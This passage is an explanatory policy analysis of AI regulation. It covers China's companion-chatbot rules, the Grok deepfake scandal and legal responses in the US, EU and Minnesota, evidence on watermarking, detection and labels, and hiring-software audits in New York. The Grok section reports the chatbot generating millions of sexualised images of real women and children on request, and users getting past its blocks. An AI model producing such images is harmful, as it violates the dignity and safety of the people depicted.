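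The Hindu accepted China's reasons for worrying about dependence but objected to its method, because a duty to intervene when users are in extreme emotional states could encourage companies to monitor them invasively. It preferred that companies submit incident reports. It also wanted India to regulate the use of AI more assertively without hindering model development, where India lags behind the United States and China.

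Incident reports would suit India in some respects. The government's 2025 guidelines already recommend a national database of AI incidents. A relative, a doctor or the police can report a suicide or a hospital admission without anyone scanning conversations. A regulator that received thirty similar reports about one service would have a good reason to investigate it.

The weakness is that dependence rarely produces an incident. Nothing happened on any one day that the widower's daughter could report. To look for such cases, Indian regulators could ask large providers for anonymous figures on how long people use the service and how many use it for hours every day. China's security assessments already include figures on users' hours and ages. Such figures would reveal nothing about any individual, but they also would not show who was dependent.

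### Do these duties reward surveillance?

The Hindu's objection applies much less to duties that give a company no reason to learn more about its customers. A two-hour reminder, for example, needs only a timer. The duty to let people leave requires the software to recognise a request to stop. To check whether a company designed its service to be addictive, an inspector can examine product targets and run test conversations with invented users.

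Age checks require everyone to hand over information so that the provider can identify minors, and they are unreliable. Just Security reports that even in China, where apps can ask for a national identity or phone number, children can register with an adult's details.

The crisis duty goes further. A chatbot already processes every message in order to reply, but the law also requires classifying people by their state of mind and, in serious cases, calling somebody else. That call may save a life, but it may also reveal a teenager's secrets to a parent she fears, and users who expect such a call may stop mentioning suicide. The draft's requirement that a human operator take over the conversation carried a similar risk. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse. China dropped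 the takeover requirement but kept the call.

The objection is strongest against the duty to notice dependence. The widower's hours on the service show heavy use, but not whether it has harmed him. The provider could learn only from what he typed that he had left his chess club. The final Measures no longer require companies to assess each user's emotions, but a company that must act on signs of dependence still has a reason to look for them.

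However, companies collect intimate conversations without any such duty. Character.AI holds the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The states say the company promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). A coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of the chats, arguing that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete them.

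The company replies that it is selling a working platform, not a stock of data, and that users' histories have to move with it so that people can keep using their accounts. Under the announced terms, accounts of users under 18 will not go to the buyer, which protects minors the company has identified but perhaps not those who gave a false age.

Rules on chat data would answer much of the objection. China's Measures let users copy and delete their chats, and forbid providers to share interaction data with third parties unless the user clearly agrees or another law allows it. These limits protect people from companies but not from the state. A system that scans conversations for signs of suicide can also scan them for political dissent. The same Measures forbid content that endangers national security or departs from "core socialist values", and require providers to cooperate with official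 inspections.

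## Sexual deepfakes: one harm under every kind of rule

Hardly anyone disputes that a fake nude picture of a real woman, made and posted without her consent, harms her, whereas people can disagree about whether a companion chatbot has harmed the widower. She can point to the picture, and it is usually already illegal, so output rules should work well here. In January 2026 they did not, because one chatbot was producing sexualised pictures of real people far faster than anyone could report them.

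### What Grok produced

Grok is the chatbot that xAI builds into X, Elon Musk's social network. On 29 December 2025, according to a report on the news site Newswav, X gave users a feature that needed only a short written request to alter a photograph of a real person. Users asked Grok to undress women and children, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses, and Grok's own account posted the results.

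The two best estimates of how many sexualised images Grok made come from the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. The Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and that at least 41% of them, about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days and classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share implies a total of about 3 million. The CCDH figure is higher partly because it includes images of men and children and covers two more days.

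The CCDH also estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Each sampled image represents 230 images, so the estimate rests on only about 100 pictures. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000, and the CCDH relied partly on AI to classify the sample. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) states that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The estimate does not support that wording, because it is not a minimum and a sexualised image of a child does not always meet the legal definition of abuse material.

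On 9 January, X limited the feature to paying users, and on 14 January it added technical restrictions on undressing people in images. Grok's separate app reportedly continued to undress people after that.

Governments at first used laws they already had. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* reports that French prosecutors opened an investigation, the UK regulator Ofcom applied the Online Safety Act's design duties, and several countries, including India, pressed X under existing rules. The European Commission began investigating under the Digital Services Act.

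New legislation took longer. Minnesota banned nudification tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, from 1 August. EU legislators added their own ban to the July amendments to the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), members approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The package also postponed the high-risk duties, so the abstentions are weak evidence of how members viewed the ban.

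### Removal within 48 hours

If a stranger copies a teacher's photograph from her school's website, uses an AI tool to turn it into a realistic nude and posts the result on a social network, the US federal TAKE IT DOWN Act lets her have it removed. Since 19 May 2026, platforms must let people request the removal of intimate images shared without their consent. Platforms must remove the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), which enforces this part of the Act. The duty covers websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for user-generated content (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026). A platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation.

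The FTC has so far enforced the Act mainly by letter. Shortly before the deadline, it sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). The day after the duty began, Newsroom America reported that the agency had sent warnings to a dozen websites. In September the agency was still inviting people to report platforms that had missed the deadline, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). No lawsuit under the Act had become public by early December. Cases take time to prepare, so six months without one does not show that platforms are complying.

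The FTC also wrote to "nudify" services, objecting in its template letter that they give people no way to request removal of the pictures. A service could add a way to request removal and still make the pictures.

The Act helps the teacher if she finds the picture. But if the stranger has the tool make a second one, it is not an identical copy, and she must send a new request. If he keeps a picture on his own computer, she has nothing to report. Removal is also slow compared with the software. In January Grok was producing about 190 sexualised images a minute, so it would have made more than 500,000 new ones in the 48 hours a platform has to remove one. Even within India's two-hour deadline, it would have made almost 23,000.

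### Punishing the person who made the image

The Act also made it a federal crime to "knowingly" publish such images, whether authentic or synthetic. That part took effect in May 2025, and almost every state also has criminal rules on deepfakes, according to the IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals. Criminal law punishes the person who chose the victim, whatever tool they used, including a model running on their own computer that no company can switch off.

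xAI takes a similar approach in its own lawsuits. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company has begun suing users who, it alleges, evaded Grok's technical blocks to make sexual images of people without their consent.

The police have to find the stranger in the teacher's case, who may be anonymous or abroad. The federal offence concerns publication, so it does not cover someone who makes a picture and shows it to nobody. Even when the image is public, Grok complicates the case, because the user typed a request and the chatbot's account posted the image. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the user had published it.

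If only one in a hundred of the CCDH's 3 million images broke a criminal law, 11 days of Grok use would have produced 30,000 offences. Prosecutors could pursue very few of them, probably too few to deter most users.

### Regulating the capability as well as the content

Older platform law separates a network's services, such as hosting and search, from the content its users post, and requires the network to deal with unlawful items. Just Security argues that Grok ended this separation, because X's own software made the pictures. Removing images and suspending accounts deals with one image or one user at a time while the software can still produce more, so moderators never catch up. Just Security compares the problem to product liability, where a manufacturer can be responsible for a design that predictably causes harm. On this view, regulators should treat the ready availability of unlawful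 images as a fault in the product, in addition to removing the images.

X's attempt to block certain prompts only in some countries supports the argument. A user in a country without the block could still make a fake picture of a British teacher, and people in Britain could see it within minutes, so her protection depends on what the software does everywhere.

This argument is convincing for a service that a company runs itself, because one change to the software protects everybody, but much less so for models that people have already downloaded, which the company can no longer change. It also depends on a content rule. An image generator's ability to draw a realistic human body is useful to a medical illustrator, so the fault lies in letting users apply that ability to an identifiable person without her consent. A regulator can't describe that fault without first defining the forbidden picture.

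Just Security also calls the Digital Services Act a poor fit, because it concentrates on how platforms host content. Vergnolle disagrees, arguing that the Act's duty to control systemic risks should have helped to prevent the scandal. She asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of the ones it has. She makes a good case about X, but the duty covers only the largest platforms and search engines, and much of the trade is on small websites. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) told a court that more than 24 million people had used "nudify" apps in a single month, citing the anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN. It also cited a study in which fewer than half of the apps asked whether the person in the picture had consented.

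### What the European ban covers

The EU's ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers these small services as well as X. It defines the harm by the output but requires safeguards in the system's design.

Its rule on intimate images requires explicit consent to the generation itself. The rule does not cover cartoons, pictures of people who do not exist, or realistic pictures that leave the intimate parts covered and show no sexual activity. Many of the bikini pictures that Grok made of adults would therefore have been lawful under the ban, however distressing they were to the women in them.

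The provider of a nudification app violates the ban because the app's intended purpose is to produce the forbidden material. An app for consensual intimate images can stay on the market, but the European Parliament and Council expect its provider to collect and demonstrate consent reliably. For a general-purpose image generator, the ban applies only if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards are inadequate. An inspector examining the January version of Grok could easily have shown that the results were reproducible, since users obtained them with a few words. By the second or third day, xAI could hardly have called them unforeseeable. Charging for the feature would have been a weak safeguard, because it reduces the number of users but still lets those who pay make the pictures.

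Deployers have a narrower duty and break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. An advertising agency that uses a badly protected generator for shoe advertisements is not liable, even if the generator once produces a nude by accident. The provider is responsible for the missing protection.

The stranger who targeted the teacher is probably not liable under the ban, because a private user is not a deployer. Punishing him is left to national criminal law. The ban also does not require anyone to remove the picture, so the teacher still needs a takedown rule if both providers and criminals ignore the law.

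The preamble states that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. EU legislators thus accepted part of Just Security's argument by regulating access to this capability, not its development.

#### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). That is more than double the maximum for breaking the marking rules. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever amount is lower. A nudification business with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €140,000, so an order to withdraw the app would probably hurt it more than the fine.

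For AI built into the largest platforms, the Commission enforces the ban itself, starting from the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires. So the Commission, which is investigating X over Grok, will also decide whether Grok's safeguards on X are good enough. This should avoid contradictory decisions, but it also means that the new ban will do little about X if, as Vergnolle fears, the Commission fails to enforce the Digital Services Act.

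### When safeguards are good enough

Critics can fairly object that "reasonable and adequate" is vague. Minnesota's legislature avoided this problem by leaving safeguards out of its act. The table compares the EU ban with the act's text, as published by the legislature.

| | European Union | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of the person shown | Makes an intimate image of an adult lawful | No exception |
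| Good safeguards | Protect the provider of a general-purpose system | No defence |
| Tools that need expert use | Outside the ban if a general-purpose system needs significant technical modification | Outside the ban if the result depends on the user's own technical or artistic skill |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use |
| Lawsuits by the victim | Left to national law | Up to three times her losses, plus punitive damages |

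Under Minnesota's text, a company whose filters stopped 999 attempts out of 1,000 could still owe half a million dollars for the one that got through. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, calls this strict liability, meaning liability without having to prove fault. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, reports that the district judge who refused xAI an injunction in September called the ban on tools "a direct response to the unique harms stemming from the new technology". On 2 October a federal appeals court suspended the ban while the case continues. xAI told that court that Grok's image tool has "rigorous protections" against such images. That claim would be central to a defence in Europe, but it would not excuse any image under the Minnesota act.

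Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, regards the act as badly drafted. He notes that in 2020 Minnesota's highest court upheld an earlier law on sharing intimate images largely because it applied only to people who shared them intentionally and without consent. The new act has neither limit. The EU's version has the consent limit, and critics find the wording of its fault standard vague.

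Recital 12 of the EU regulation makes the phrase more precise by listing measures for successive stages of a system's life. A provider can remove sexual images from the training data and train the model to refuse certain requests. It can screen prompts and run a classifier on each image before showing it. After release, it can restrict accounts, look for patterns of abuse and act on complaints. An inspector can fairly quickly check whether a company has taken any of these measures. The regulation also allows legitimate testing that attempts to produce child abuse material, where national law permits it. Without that exception, testing a safeguard could itself break the ban.

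But the list is only a set of examples, and the preamble guides interpretation without adding duties. It measures safeguards against the state of the art but sets no maximum failure rate. If users made 3 million attempts and the safeguards stopped 99.9% of them, 3,000 pictures would still get through. A company could describe that as excellent performance, but the women in the pictures could reasonably disagree. Regulators can compare providers' results on the same test requests, but this shows only which company is doing better, and the whole industry may be doing badly.

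The duty to correct misuse is easier to apply. Providers must respond when they see people getting past the safeguards or receive reports of it. Suppose the teacher tells a provider exactly which request produced her picture, and an inspector finds that the same request still works a month later. The inspector then has a dated complaint and a repeatable result, and does not need to decide what the state of the art is.

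## Whether marks survive and labels change what people believe

A labelling rule usually has no complainant who can point to a specific item, as the teacher could when a stranger turned her photograph into a nude. Somebody has to pick out the AI-made items from everything people upload, and the labels then have to make viewers' beliefs more accurate. Critics of output rules doubt both steps. China has the longest record on identifying AI-made items, and researchers have tested how labels affect beliefs in a series of experiments.

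### Ten months of labelling in China

In *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab reviews roughly the first ten months of China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025. Qian finds that AI companies label their output, though often in ways that suit their business, and that platforms don't reliably detect unlabelled AI content.

The broadcaster Thai PBS reported that after four months, Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and other large services had put "AI-generated" labels on more than 150 billion items, and leading social networks had added on-screen notices to more than 220 million. Most of the 150 billion were presumably chatbot answers that nobody posted, so the difference between the two figures does not show how many labels went missing.

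Some providers charge for output without a visible label. ByteDance's image and video service Dreamina puts a visible mark on free users' output but not on paying subscribers' output, which Chinese law permits if the hidden label remains. ByteDance's overseas video service, Seedance 2.0, omits the visible mark by default, and people in China can still access it.

Platforms have the harder job. Chinese internet users upload more than 130 million videos a day, and the social network Rednote alone receives over 9 million posts. In February 2026 a researcher found many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote. In early June, after a new enforcement campaign had begun, Qian still found many there and on WeChat. These observations come from browsing, so they show that platforms often miss AI videos, but not what share they miss.

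Platforms also mislabel human work as AI-generated. Users of Rednote and Weibo complain that the platforms flagged text they wrote themselves, and digital artists receive "may contain AI" notices so often that some now livestream their drawing to prove the work is theirs. Qian argues that false flags and missed AI content reinforce each other, because creators who fear a false flag look for ways around the detector, and those methods also help people who want to hide their use of AI.

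China has no binding standard for how much unlabelled AI content a platform must find or how often it may be wrong.

#### What the regulator did

The Cyberspace Administration of China began with apps and moved on to users' accounts and then to ByteDance.

| Date | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 | Mobile apps that failed to label | Warnings, orders to comply, removal from app stores |
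| 12 February 2026 | Accounts posting unlabelled AI content | 13,421 accounts penalised, more than 543,000 items removed |
| 28 April 2026 | ByteDance's Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI | Warnings, orders to comply, unspecified penalties for individuals |
| April to September 2026 | All misuse of AI tools | More than 11.6 million items removed, about 75,000 accounts penalised |

Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* (2025) reports the November action, and TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) gives the February figures. The violations included invented stories and impersonations of public figures, which means many of the posts would have been unlawful even with a label. Li's *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (2026) calls this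 the first major enforcement action the authorities had disclosed under the labelling rules.

The April case matters more for marking at the source, because the regulator acted against services that make the content. Reuters reported that three ByteDance services, including Jianying (the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut) and Jimeng AI (the Chinese name for Dreamina), had not effectively implemented the required labels. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) adds that the regulator found breaches of the Cybersecurity Law as well as the labelling rules. The authorities announced no fine and did not explain what the services had done wrong, so other companies learned little about where the limits are.

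The last row of the table combines two phases of one campaign, as reported in HKCNA's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象* (2026). It covers violent material, impersonation and harm to minors as well as missing labels. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports only the second phase, with 5.61 million items.

These totals are small compared with the number of uploads. OCPL cites an earlier campaign that cleared 960,000 items in two months. In sixty days people would have uploaded about 7.8 billion videos, or roughly 8,000 for every item cleared. The comparison is loose, because the 960,000 included more than unlabelled AI content and most uploads needed no action. A bigger problem with using removal totals as evidence is that they rise both when enforcement improves and when violations increase.

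### How many generators mark and how many platforms label

Outside China, independent testers have measured the rates directly. They make a known number of AI images, post them and count the labels.

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators well before the EU's duties began. They found machine-readable marks in the output of 19 (38%), though five of those marked only some of their images. Nine generators added a visible label, but users of five could switch it off or pay to remove it, which left four (8%) that always labelled a deepfake. Marking was much more common among companies that ran their own models, at eight out of ten, but the marks were often missing from the output of smaller apps built on those models. Of the 40 providers whose location the researchers checked, only three were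 in an EU country, so European inspectors will mostly be dealing with companies outside the EU.

The news site Indicator has twice audited what platforms do with marked files. For *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* (October 2025), its reporters published 516 AI-made posts on five platforms, and the platforms labelled 169 (33%). *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform not to improve.

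The March audit also contains the best evidence in favour of marking. According to *AI disclosure on social media* by IPTC, the standards body for news photographs, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled every image and video made with OpenAI's models. Some images from Meta's tool were labelled on Meta's Instagram but not on LinkedIn, TikTok or YouTube. Marks can therefore work almost perfectly when the provider writes them in a form that the platform reads, and the low averages come largely from companies that have not set this up.

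Indicator's testers chose mainstream tools and posted the files themselves, so they had no reason to hide anything. The non-profit AI Forensics instead examined real users' posts that appeared in search results. It found labels on about half of the AI imagery on TikTok and 23% on Instagram, although the Instagram figure is based on only 13 posts.

All these audits describe voluntary practice, because the EU and Californian duties started in August 2026. In an early check on the new regime that summer, Indicator and WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 large providers and found none for seven of them, as reported in Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Only one of the other six detectors recognised every image made by its own company's generator.

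### Error rates of the techniques

Even a company that fully complies with the law depends on techniques that make mistakes. The European Commission commissioned three studies to inform its code of practice, one on text, one on audio, and one on images and video, and published them together in May 2026 (*Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content*).

Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, concludes that no technique for pictures and video fully works in every context, and that researchers have no common benchmark for watermarks and almost no experience of them in real use. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, finds that methods for text come close to meeting each of the AI Act's requirements individually, but that none meets them all.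 There is a trade-off between marks that survive heavy editing and marks that nobody can forge, and a forged mark could make a harmful text look like the work of an innocent company.

Google has watermarked Gemini's text answers since 2024, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would do the same for every Claude model released after the EU deadline. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, could not test either company's system from outside, so they ran the published version of Google's method on two open models. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, it recognised 39% of watermarked 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. None of the passages had been edited.

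The shortest answers that need a watermark under the EU's code are just over 200 tokens long. If the companies' own systems perform like the public one, a detector will miss the watermark in about three in five of these answers. The companies may do better, since they can apply the watermark more strongly and train a better detector, but neither has published its error rates. Nemecek and colleagues consider this secrecy a worse failure than the technique's limits. On program code, the public system's detector scored 0.55 and 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing, but this matters little in Europe because the Commission's guidelines exempt source code.

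The watermark did little harm to the writing. A model acting as judge preferred the watermarked answer about as often as the plain one. On coding problems, one model's success rate fell by three percentage points, and the other's did not fall.

Detecting unmarked files requires forensic software of the kind WITNESS criticised in India. OCPL cites tests in which commercial detectors scored 91% on images made entirely by AI and 55% on real images that AI had partly altered. Accuracy can also fall by up to 40 percentage points when the images come from a model the detector was not trained on.

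### One day of uploads

A detector with a good score can still wrongly flag many videos, because most of the videos it checks were not made by AI. Suppose AI made 10% of the 130 million videos that people upload in China each day, and a platform ran them all through a detector that catches 90% of the AI-made videos and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The detector would flag about 17.6 million videos a day, and a third of them would not be AI-made.

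The detector catches 11.7 million of the 13 million AI-made videos and misses 1.3 million. It also flags 5.85 million of the 117 million videos that people made themselves, so a third of its 17.55 million flags a day are wrong.

When AI-made videos are rarer, a larger share of the flags are wrong. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that people in China made more than 2 billion AI audio and video clips in 2025, an average of about 5.5 million a day. If AI-made videos were 4% of uploads, which is roughly consistent with that figure, 57% of the flags would be wrong. But clip production had grown 14-fold in a year, so an assumed share of 10% may soon be too low.

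Correcting false flags also takes reviewers' time. If one in ten of the 5.85 million creators appealed and each case took three minutes to review, the platforms would need more than 3,600 people working eight-hour shifts every day just to handle the appeals.

Marks change these numbers unexpectedly. Suppose platforms could read a mark on 67% of the AI-made videos, the best rate in Indicator's audit.

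| Method | AI-made videos labelled | AI-made videos missed | Human-made videos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 11.7 million | 1.3 million | 5.85 million |
| Marks, then a detector for unmarked files | 12.6 million | 0.4 million | 5.85 million |
| Marks only | 8.7 million | 4.3 million | None |

Adding marks to a detector cuts the misses by two-thirds but doesn't reduce the number of people wrongly flagged, because their videos have no mark and still go through the detector. The detector's own flags become less reliable, with 60% of them wrong, because it now has fewer AI-made videos to find among the same 117 million others. China's rules require something like the second method, softened by the "suspected" notice. California's platform duty, which starts in January 2027, requires only the third.

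The third method is easier to defend if a false accusation does more harm than a missing label. But the 4.3 million unlabelled videos would probably include most of the deliberate fakes, and viewers used to seeing labels may trust those videos more than they would have before.

### What a label does to belief

Of the experiments testing whether viewers react that way, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), has the most representative sample. In mid-2024 they showed 3,861 randomly sampled British adults an article about universal basic income laid out like a BBC news page. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it, next to a small "AI" icon.

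The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It also made people less interested in the policy, but it did not change their support for the policy or make them worry more about misinformation in general. Its effect on perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. In 2024, more than half of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the effect may be different today, and perhaps weaker.

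The article was ordinary news, and the label made people doubt it slightly. Labels on false material seem to work in the intended direction. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews recent experiments, reports that labels describing how a post was made and labels warning that it might mislead both reduced belief in misleading posts. The labels about how a post was made had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it. The warnings, alone or combined with those labels, were better at discouraging sharing.

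The same review reports that labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with those images. But people also became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. In effect, they judged whether a claim was true partly by whether its image was labelled. DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* describes what is probably the same experiment, which German researchers ran with 1,300 participants.

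Psychologists call the gain in credibility for unlabelled items the "implied truth effect". *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), summarising earlier work on credibility warnings, reports that the effect persists even after researchers explain to participants how the labelling works. A notice that unlabelled posts may also be AI-made would therefore probably not remove it.

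Labels also affect the honest people who use them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which people who disclosed their use of AI lost trust, whether or not the audience already suspected it. In another experiment, labelling Airbnb profiles as AI-written reduced trust in them only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing, which social media feeds now contain. China asks users to declare their AI content, and these results suggest that people who do so honestly lose some credibility.

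Most of these studies asked people for ratings or intentions after a single sitting. None measured what people believed after months of seeing labels every day, when they might learn what a label means or stop noticing it.

### What would settle the dispute

The question about finding AI content is easier to settle. An auditor could repeat Indicator's test in spring 2027, a few months after California's platform duty takes effect, and add smaller generators and a large batch of human-made videos. Supporters of marking would have a strong case if platforms labelled nine in ten AI-made posts and wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand human-made posts. In the invented example, that false-flag rate would mean 117,000 mistakes a day instead of 5.85 million, and only one flag in a hundred would be wrong. If labelling rates stayed near two-thirds even for mainstream tools, a legal duty would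 have added little to what LinkedIn and Pinterest already did voluntarily.

A study of how labels affect belief must also measure belief in unlabelled posts. Suppose a feed contains 100 false videos made with AI and 300 made in other ways, such as old footage with a misleading caption. Platforms label 90 of the AI videos, and each label reduces belief by 0.163 points, the figure from the British experiment, for a total reduction of about 14.7 points. If the other 310 false videos each gained just 0.05 points of credibility because they had no label, the labels would do slightly more harm than good. If the only false videos in the feed were the 100 made with AI, each of the ten unlabelled ones would have to gain almost 1.5 points to cancel the benefit, which is hardly plausible.

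The answer therefore depends on how much of the false content in people's feeds is AI-made and on how viewers react. A large platform could find out by showing labels to a random half of its users for several months, then asking both halves about the same true and false claims, with and without AI images. If the half who saw labels believed fewer false claims overall and no fewer true ones, the case for labels would be strong. If they only moved their trust from labelled falsehoods to unlabelled ones, regulators would do better to keep the hidden marks for journalists and investigators, who check one file at a time, and drop the visible labels.

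## Whether duties and audits change what companies do

Critics of conduct rules also doubt their effect, arguing that a company can complete every assessment and publish every notice without changing what it does. Most AI conduct rules in force are too new to test that claim, but two older regimes offer some evidence. New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act is not an AI law, but it relies on similar duties. Under it, the largest online platforms have had to assess their risks every year since 2023, and outside auditors have checked their compliance since 2024.

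### New York's hiring audits

New York's Local Law 144 applies to employers whose software substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Each year they must hire an independent auditor to test the software for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software. The main statistic is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. An employer could report a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, because the law sets no minimum and does not require anyone to fix the software. The city relied on publicity, applicants' choices and the threat of discrimination claims to push employers towards fairer tools.

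For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as a job-seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report.

Nobody can tell from those figures whether most of the employers broke the law. If 200 of the 267 employers used software that the law covers, 7% of those 200 had published an audit, but if only 15 used it, 93% had. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no report cannot know whether the employer broke the law or never had to obey it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

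Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every public audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the level below which the four-fifths rule suggests a closer look.

The published ratios are also less certain than they appear, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, which gives women a ratio of 0.8, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150 and their ratio about 0.53. If all 50 advanced instead, the ratio would be 1.2. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the real audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could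 have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones.

Some audits could not have detected bias. The law allows test data when an employer has too little real data, and in one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function.

#### How the city enforced the law

New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the audits that 32 companies had published and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

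Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 names came from researchers' lists of companies that had published audits. The review therefore could not catch an employer that had published nothing. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits.

The department relied on complaints to find those employers, and it received two in the whole period, according to Hoodline (2026). It cited this small number when it told the City Council that it would continue its "education-first approach". But the comptroller's staff found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Rejected applicants also rarely know that software ranked them, especially if the employer has not posted the notice. Two complaints are therefore very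 weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly and to ask employers for demonstrations of their software. It refused to look for violations without a complaint, to study why there were so few complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found.

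WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the FTC under President Biden, as well as a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division. Its priorities include algorithmic decision-making, but also junk fees and subscription cancellation. A council bill from May would also create a city AI office with its own complaint portal. The department can no longer cite a lack of resources, its main excuse, but the changes are too recent to show whether employers will respond.

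#### What employers did

Some employers changed their hiring practices even without enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some stopped using the tools, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Dropping the software may not have helped applicants, because nobody has to audit the recruiters who replace it.

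### Risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act applies its heaviest duties to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess how their services could contribute to systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to fundamental rights, and reduce the risks they find. They must also pay an independent auditor to check their compliance and publish the results. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

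In the second round of audits, published in late 2025, 19 of 21 services received a negative overall opinion, according to KPMG, one of the auditors. However, a service can fail overall because of a few obligations among many. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* uses KPMG's figures to compare the auditors' conclusions on individual obligations.

| Conclusion on each obligation | First round | Second round |
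|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

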